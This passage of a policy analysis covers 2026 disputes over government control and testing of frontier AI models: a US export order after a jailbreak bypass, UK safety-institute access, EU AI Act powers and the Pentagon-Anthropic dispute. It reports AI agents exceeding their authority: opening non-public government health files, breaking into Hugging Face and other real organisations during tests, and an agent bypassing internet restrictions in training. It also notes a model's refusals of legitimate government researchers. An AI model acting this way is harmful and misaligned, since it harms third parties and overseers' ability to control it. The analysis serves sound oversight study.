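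The decision may have been right despite the bad process, because the NSA may have had strong secret grounds for concern. But without a stated standard, other developers could not learn from the case. A company with a similar filter did not know whether to strengthen it, test it again or leave it alone. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, every developer would have to stop releasing models, since none can yet prevent all jailbreaks. According to Herrera and Nolan, many experts in AI security say that every current model is open to some form of jailbreak and that there is no known technical fix. If those experts are right and officials really insisted on a filter that nobody could bypass, as press accounts suggested, no developer could have met the demand.

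Officials had more precise tools. A few weeks earlier they had asked Anthropic to cut off one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to it. For Fable 5 they could have asked for the new filter and left the rest of the model running, or required Anthropic to send all hacking-related requests to a weaker model until the filter was ready. Sacks would reply that they did ask for a fix and that Amodei refused. Even if he is right, a power to order that fix would have solved the problem with much less disruption, and export law only lets officials choose whether to require a licence. Rasser draws the same conclusion, which is why he wants a new agency with milder remedies.

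Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but the application would have gone to the department that had just issued the order. Legion's suit shows why a court is little help in a case like this. Even if a company sues within 11 days, the dispute may end before a judge decides anything, and a smaller developer could go bankrupt while it waits.

The order led to some changes that safety reviewers would want. Besides the new filter, Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to lend them staff during the tests. It also promised to quickly report serious jailbreaks to officials and to set aside computing power for government research. Some of these promises extend work that was nearly two years old, and the company might have agreed to more testing without a shutdown. Amodei had written days before the order that the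 government should be able to block dangerous models after an independent assessment, with protection against favouritism.

The case may also have made companies more reluctant to report faults. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, acted responsibly by telling it about the bypass. But Amazon's chief executive then mentioned the bypass to officials, and within a day they had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best products. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about having "snitched". A researcher who finds the next bypass might tell only the developer, while a competitor might report every small fault to officials. An agreed severity scale would help with both problems, because officials would then respond to minor faults with less drastic measures.

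### What the shutdown did to allies

Foreign governments and companies had been asking for Mythos since April. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The firm named in press reports said the suspicion had no basis.

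The additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan. This may be the strongest argument for some government check on foreign access. Anthropic was choosing which foreign companies could use a tool that finds secret ways into other people's networks, and it could not see the US government's intelligence about those companies. But if one partner out of roughly 160 is doubtful, the remedy is to examine that partner.

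The order instead treated every ally alike, and it classed both a French cyber agency and a criminal in the same city as foreign persons. As worded, it required even UK AISI staff, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, to get a licence to continue examining them. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, which presumably included the earlier Mythos Preview. Foreign partners that already had that model could therefore probably keep using it to search for flaws, which limited the damage to allied defence.

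More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Three days later, at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, Amodei urged leaders, including Macron and Trump, to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. An Anthropic executive in Seoul meanwhile told reporters that the models would return within days.

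The shutdown gave allies an example of the dependence on foreign cyber capabilities that the EU acknowledged in its July action plan. An ally could respond by signing an agreement directly with Washington. The agreement would probably provide better models than a backup outside American control, but it would not protect the ally from another letter.

Foreign defenders also waited longest. From 1 July, anyone abroad with an ordinary account could again use Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. But the 26 June approvals for Mythos 5, the version made for security teams, covered only a set of US organisations. On 30 June Anthropic said only that it was still working with the government to extend access to the other domestic and international Glasswing partners, and gave no date. For a while, a foreign bank's staff could therefore use Fable 5 while its security team was still waiting for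 Mythos 5.

### From one letter to a general rule

The "is informed" letters about chips often led to published rules, so companies had reason to expect a rule for models. Mayer Brown described how Commerce could write one using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for new items without a permanent entry. Commerce could publish the technical features that make a model worth controlling, and developers could then check their own models before release. The four House members had asked whether any general control would go through public comment.

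The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on remote access covers chips, not models. A Canadian who sends a question to a model in Virginia is not renting chips in a foreign data centre, so the rule does not settle whether the answer she gets is an export.

A general rule on models would be fairer than a letter to one company, but the government would still have to decide what to control. A rule on weights would miss almost every customer, because customers never receive them. A rule on access would reach every customer abroad, including the allies whom another part of the Commerce Department is trying to win as buyers. Controlling only dangerous answers would be the most precise option, but someone would have to test how reliably each model's filters block them. Reddie sees policy moving in that direction, from the model itself to who may use it and for what, and he notes that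 developers would then do much of the checking. The government would still need its own testers to judge whether the developers were doing it well.

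## Who tests the models that allies use

An ally that buys an American model also has to judge the model's filters, usually with fewer people. The ally can trust the American tests, run its own, or rely on a regulator that can demand answers from the developer.

Trusting American tests is the cheapest option, and an ally with no testing body may have no alternative. But CAISI has stopped publishing its reviews of American models, so the ally may be relying on results it cannot read. American testers also have little reason to look for faults that matter only abroad. A tester in Maryland could easily miss that a model refuses in English to help someone attack a power station but agrees in Estonian.

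An ally that runs its own tests needs skilled staff, secure computers and access to the model before release. Britain has the staff and the computers, but its access depends on the developers' goodwill and, as it learned in September 2026, on the White House.

### Britain's access before the dispute

UK AISI has no legal right to see anyone's model. It built up its access through voluntary agreements, including one from April 2024 in which the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, as AISI announced. OpenAI and Anthropic let both governments' researchers examine their models, classifiers and training data, according to CyberScoop. Testers who can study a classifier can look directly for gaps in it, instead of only sending prompts and guessing why some got through.

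By April 2026 UK AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, which put Britain well ahead of its neighbours. Politico found that only one of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe would confirm it was talking to Anthropic about the model. That agency, Germany's BSI, had not been able to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

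Outsiders cannot check how complete this access was. In January a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

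The first publicly known gap came on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations had received the model, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies. At about the same time, Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

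Members of Parliament were already trying to question the institute. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to its director, Henry de Zoete, to press for a meeting it had first requested in July. In a letter published later that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In effect, Anthropic had applied the same rule to a foreign government's safety testers as to foreign customers.

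### The White House request

Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge first reported in Politico on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico relied on two anonymous sources, one a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

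The administration wanted American systems to be secure before the models went to partners. The senior official said that the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The official's claim could still be true if American testers had tested the model before UK AISI did.

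Security is a reasonable argument for an American head start, since officials may want to patch their own systems first. It justifies delaying foreign customers more than foreign testers, because a few testers can work under supervision on the developer's own servers. American officials could have replied that testing is risky too, since UK AISI had reported in August that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people, but none of the press accounts mentions an American official citing that incident.

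American testers can also get early access without excluding the British. Suppose the Americans use the full 30 days that the executive order allows, and UK AISI needs eight days, the time it had with Claude Opus 4.5. If UK AISI has to wait for the Americans to finish and the developer launches on day 31, it gets almost no time before the release. If both teams start on day one, both finish before the release. A request to let Americans test first can therefore end British pre-deployment testing without forbidding it, unless the developer agrees to launch later.

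The British government publicly played down the news. It said the institute was still working closely with Washington and the companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had met Trump two days before the story appeared. He had also gone to the United Nations that week to offer Britain as an "honest broker" on AI, with the institute in a leading role.

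Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". OpenAI declined to comment, and public accounts don't name any OpenAI model it withheld. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but Mythos 5.1 is the only withheld model the press has identified.

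Politico called the White House message a request, while Bloomberg later described a policy that "required" White House approval. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic. It had lost two products to an export-control letter three months earlier, so it had good reason to treat an official's request as an order.

### The reversal and what Britain lost

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration was again letting developers give UK AISI early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Narayan confirmed the access in a speech the next day. He credited weeks of talks, some at the UN and others at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Washington did not publicly explain the change, but the Telegraph wrote that Narayan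 had lobbied for it.

The institute's only confirmed loss is the pre-release test of Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's and 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, but officials may have made the request well before Politico heard of it.

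UK AISI could not have used all of that time anyway. After its August incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and set up live monitoring of its tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work only at the end of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 in late August, the institute might have tested the model's safeguards but postponed the most dangerous hacking tests. An ally can therefore lose testing time even when Washington does nothing to cause the delay.

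Access has since resumed, at least in part. Narayan said on 12 October that the institute was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, but Google had already announced that model at the end of September, so his statement does not show that the testers had it before the announcement. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that by December the institute had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model.

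The agreement may not last. When Bloomberg asked about that, Narayan said a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Oxford researchers have given Parliament a similar warning, as reported in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

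### What European law requires

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a legal right to examine models. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

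The EU AI Act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must try to make the model misbehave as part of their testing, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. They must do safety work before a launch but don't need permission for it to go ahead, though they may face questions from regulators afterwards.

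Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. If the developer does not fix a serious problem, the Commission can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it.

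A company that breaks the rules or refuses access to the model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

These powers have two large gaps for an ally worried about defence. The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a defence ministry buys a special version of a model for its secret network, it has to arrange the testing itself. The developer still has duties for the public version, and the ministry may learn something from that paperwork, but the Commission will not check how well the secret system identifies targets.

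The Act also applies only to models on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so the Commission had no European sales to restrict. An American decision to offer a model only domestically can therefore leave European testers without access to it, even though hackers might later use it, or a stolen copy, against European hospitals.

In November 2026 a House of Commons committee recommended a law that would give a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, the power to require independent checks of safety claims and to delay or prohibit deployment. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such a law would help against a developer that wanted to sell in Britain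 without British testing. It would help much less against an American export order, because the developer could obey the order and leave the British market.

### Models that reached Europe late

American companies often blame European rules when they launch a product late in the EU or not at all. The known cases have several causes, and the AI Act is not clearly the main one in any of them.

| Model | What happened in the EU | Who or what held it back |
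|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Arrived in July, after a March launch in the United States and Britain | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted to see Google's assessment of the risks to personal data |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images, 2024 | Meta withheld them | Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment; its main dispute was over training on Europeans' data |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Most cyber agencies could not test it | Anthropic chose a small group of partners |
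| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic switched them off | The US Commerce Department's export order |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No access at launch | Anthropic limited it to US organisations while coordinating with Washington |

The early delays are good evidence that European law can slow a launch, but the law was mostly the EU's data-protection regulation. Bard reached Europe before the AI Act existed. In the 2026 cases, the American government or the developer imposed the restrictions. By December, the Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for only four months, so those powers may still cause delays.

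The Trump administration objects to European technology rules in general. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its territory, and it maintains that its rules bind every company that sells there, including European ones.

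The text of the AI Act supports the Commission, since a French developer with an equally powerful model has the same duties as an American one. But most developers whose models cross the 10²⁵ threshold are American or Chinese, so the neutral rule applies mainly to foreign companies. The American complaint is strongest when the EU makes a company repeat a test it has already passed at home. But Washington also treated companies according to nationality in its September request, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from foreign testers because the two companies were American.

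### The Australian Medicare case

Testing before release would not have given Australia everything it needed in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines opened non-public files on a government health portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider break-in.

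OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Officials told the public on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The government therefore went at least ten weeks without hearing from OpenAI that an agent had been in its files, and OpenAI knew for at least ten of those days. If the agent had found a flaw that let anyone in, a criminal could have used it throughout those weeks.

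A tester might have caught this behaviour beforehand by watching the agent do ordinary research. A benchmark of hacking ability probably wouldn't have revealed it, just as it could fail to reveal GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks.

An affected government needs the developer to tell it quickly, say exactly what the agent opened, and keep the records so that investigators can check. It also needs somebody at the company who can stop the agent at once. Other governments that run similar portals need a warning, in case the agent did the same there. The ally doesn't need a laboratory for any of this, but it does need an agreement that the developer will take seriously.

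European law offers a partial precedent. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. OpenAI took at least twice that long to tell Australia. But the Act defines a serious incident largely by the harm it causes, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so an agent reading a few files might not qualify. The developer also reports to the authorities, who then have to tell the victim.

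The United States moved in the same direction in October, when a new White House task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. An ally would still need Washington to promise to pass the reports on. Britain is writing procedures for containing incidents with AI agents and supporting the people affected. UK AISI and its Australian counterpart could share information about incidents more directly by extending an agreement they made in May, which AISI says covers sharing research findings and working together on how to evaluate models.

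### What mutual recognition would take

UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest simulated network, and few countries have the resources to do the same. Rasser proposes mutual recognition among allies, which would let other countries accept the institute's results instead. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham said on 30 November that he was opening up the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

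For Britain to rely on an American result, say, the two governments would have to share:

- **The exact model:** which version the testers had, and which filters were on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a result for one could mislead a buyer of the other.
- **The method:** the tasks, the tools the model could use, how many attempts it got and how the testers scored them.
- **The threshold:** how bad a result has to be before officials act. One country may tolerate a filter that fails once in 100 attempts, and another may not.
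- **The raw records:** enough of the model's actual output for the other side to check a sample.
- **Later changes:** notice of each significant update and each serious incident, since either can make an old result worthless.

The two sides would also need reason to trust each other's competence. They could test the same model separately and compare results. UK AISI and CAISI went further and assessed Kimi K3 together, but it was a Chinese model already on sale, so neither government had secrets of its own to protect.

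Governments have done something similar for ordinary security products. About 30 countries, including the United States, accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The criteria are public, but automatic acceptance is mostly limited to fairly basic levels of scrutiny. For more demanding uses, governments tend to rely on their own evaluators or a smaller group of close partners. Frontier models also change more between versions than firewalls do.

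Executive Order 14409 makes nearly every item on the list harder to share when the tests cover hacking. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, and RUSI describes early access to each model as exclusive to the US government. An ally might learn only that a model fell below the threshold. Without knowing the threshold or the NSA's tasks, it could not tell whether the model was nearly harmless or just under the threshold.

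American officials have good reasons for secrecy. The tasks may reveal which attacks the NSA knows about, and a developer that saw them could train its model to do badly on them. Each additional country that has a copy makes a leak more likely. Britain and Australia already exchange secret intelligence with the United States and might gain access under the same arrangements. The European Commission would find secret results harder to use, because a company it fines can go to court and ask to see the evidence.

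The two governments could share less and still gain something. Suppose the NSA and UK AISI each ran their own tests on 20 older models, and the NSA told the British only which models had passed. If their results matched on 19 of the 20, Britain would have some reason to trust the NSA's next pass without seeing the test tasks. But 20 models is a small sample, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 75%. The results would also be weak evidence about a new model with abilities that none of the old ones had.

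An ally can more safely rely on a secret American warning about a model than on a secret American assurance that it is safe. If the NSA wrongly warns against a model, a British hospital loses a few weeks with a useful tool, but if the NSA wrongly clears one, the hospital may connect a dangerous model to patient records. The two governments could therefore start by agreeing to share every failed test promptly, and recognize passes only after they have compared more results.

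## Whether government contracts change developers' safety decisions

The developer usually decides whether a model is ready, even when someone else runs the tests, and a large customer may influence that decision. Pressure on safety review is different from pressure on limits on use, which are the rules about what a customer may do with a model it already has. For example, an army might ask a developer to lift a limit on use so that it can plan air strikes with a chatbot. It might also push the developer to cut safety review short by delivering the chatbot before testing is finished.

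The best-known quarrel between a developer and the Pentagon was about limits on use.

### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then gave it a top-secret clearance with those limits in place.

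The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

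Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

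The court's account of these months contains no demand that Anthropic shorten a test. Cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own tests on each new Claude model before the department approves it for operations, and the dispute did not change that arrangement.

### A supplier's veto and a model's reliability

The Pentagon's main argument is that officials who answer to voters should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for the company to answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system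 keeps control over lawful uses.

Michael repeated the case on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which is much of what military contractors do. Those restrictions go well beyond the two limits in the court record. He may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter than the Pentagon's.

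Amodei justified Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons by saying that current models were not reliable enough, judging from the company's training and testing of Claude, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He justified the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

Better testing could narrow the disagreement about weapons. Few officers would want Claude choosing targets alone if it mistook one ambulance in 20 for a tank, but Anthropic's objection would be much weaker if the rate were one in a million. The court's summary of the emails gives no such error rate. Testing can't settle the disagreement about surveillance, which concerns how much a government should know about its citizens.

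The veto argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do. But it does little to justify Hegseth's order, which would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Anthropic also could not technically enforce its limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model already installed there. A breach would have led to a contract dispute rather than a system that stopped working in battle.

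### Two court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws and each required a separate challenge. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

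The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

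The majority read the second law as covering unintended risks. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after installation. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

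Both rulings can stand, since they concern different laws. The general ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic is gone, but the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of what contractors supply. A missile maker could presumably use Claude to schedule staff leave but not use it in the missile's guidance software.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Unless it also reverses the ruling in this case, the Pentagon can keep excluding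 Claude.

### Parts of the NSA lose Mythos 5

The government kept using Anthropic's models during the dispute. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used them to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and press reports in April said the NSA had begun using Mythos.

In late June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, one of the best frontier models. The agency is supposed to measure the hacking ability of such models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the loss to the White House, while Nextgov's version linked it to the supply-chain dispute. It also happened during the June export order, when Anthropic had switched the model off for its customers. Neither version attributes the loss to tests showing that the NSA could not use the model safely.

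### When a safeguard looks like a veto

The Washington ruling could still affect safety review, because the majority counted a model's refusals against its maker. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This was apparently a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose staff were using the ordinary commercial model. A filter that blocks public questions about how to make a virus more contagious can also block a government virologist who needs the answer for her work. Anthropic worked with the CDC to solve the problem, and nothing in the California record suggests that the agency suspected bad faith.

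If a developer's tests show that its biology filter is too weak, strengthening it will cause more refusals, including some at government laboratories, and the Pentagon could now cite those refusals as a supply-chain risk. The termination clause in Trump's Memorandum 11 may add to the worry, since it also leaves unclear what conduct would lead a company to lose its contracts. Seventeen former national-security officials made a similar argument in support of Anthropic's request for a rehearing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that developers may avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a supply-chain-risk designation. This is a prediction, and the article gives no example of a developer that has weakened a filter for this reason.

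A developer can avoid some of the conflict by making a separate government version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But a team that may already be short of time then has to test that version too.

### Decisions about safety itself

Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case for suspecting that the Pentagon influenced a safety decision, mainly because of its timing. The policy sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped that pledge and took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum.

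Competition is a better explanation than pressure from the Pentagon. Semafor's February report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same reasoning appears in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a careful team loses ground to a careless one. A comprehensive rewrite of a safety policy also takes longer than a day. It could have been under way during the autumn quarrel with the Pentagon, so the date alone does not rule out some influence. But Lin's detailed account of the negotiations never mentions the policy, and a company trying to please Hegseth would more likely have given him what he was asking for.

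Anthropic took a similar line with investors in its October prospectus. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals did, but would slow its development only if the whole industry slowed too.

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, by contrast, delayed some training over the summer. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

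A second pause followed in September. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead attributed the wider pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites during the summer. In that account, the government figures as a victim of the agents, not as a customer.

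Reuters then reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. This is the clearest case here of safety review stopping a release.

Government demand evidently did not prevent any of these decisions, even though the Pentagon and the NSA both wanted OpenAI's models. It is harder to know whether demand shortened them. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, and GPT-6 Astra went to its first customers on 3 September. The dates are close together, but ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil nearly two months late, and OpenAI also had many private customers waiting. The public accounts do not show whether anyone in government asked the company to hurry.

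Under the Pentagon's buying rule, OpenAI would have faced no penalty for shelving the model. Hegseth wants models within 30 days of their public release, so the deadline doesn't apply to a model that is never released. The rule does more to discourage developers from releasing a model publicly while holding back the government version for further tests.

#### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also slowed down that summer. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic's prospectus says the company also delayed training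 a powerful new model because of security concerns.

Halting the cyber evaluations made accidents less likely but temporarily reduced safety testing. Government demand is again not known to have influenced the decision. An official worried about foreign spies might have urged the company to improve its security before training a stronger model, but none of these accounts describes such a request.

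OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rough comparison. OpenAI was selling to the Pentagon in August, while the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic from its systems. If military contracts strongly discouraged developers from stopping work, OpenAI should have been less willing to pause than Anthropic, but both paused in the same month. This is weak evidence because there are only two companies and different accidents led to their decisions, but it does count against the idea that a defence contract makes a pause impossible.

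### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

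These commitments cover safety review and do not address limits on use. Anthropic could therefore sign four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from Pentagon systems, and neither side had to change its position on surveillance or weapons.

The board committee might matter most when a test reveals a problem just before a launch. If a safety engineer reports only to the manager responsible for the launch date, that manager may not pass her warning on. The committee could ask to see the results and postpone the release. But its directors also answer to shareholders, and under the accord they would face no legal penalty for going ahead.

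The government could make the accord more effective by using its buying power. For instance, the Pentagon could refuse to install a new model until the auditor confirmed that the developer had completed its planned tests. A contract would then reward careful testing, but the reported terms include no such condition.

### How much government money is at stake

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The Pentagon later cancelled its contracts with the company. The table compares the agreement with Anthropic's revenue, as if the Pentagon had spent the full amount at an even rate. The revenue figures come from the company's filings, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and *Anthropic IPO*.

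| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Pentagon agreement at its maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | $3.43 billion | $50 million | 1.5% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $50 million | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $25 million | 0.15% |

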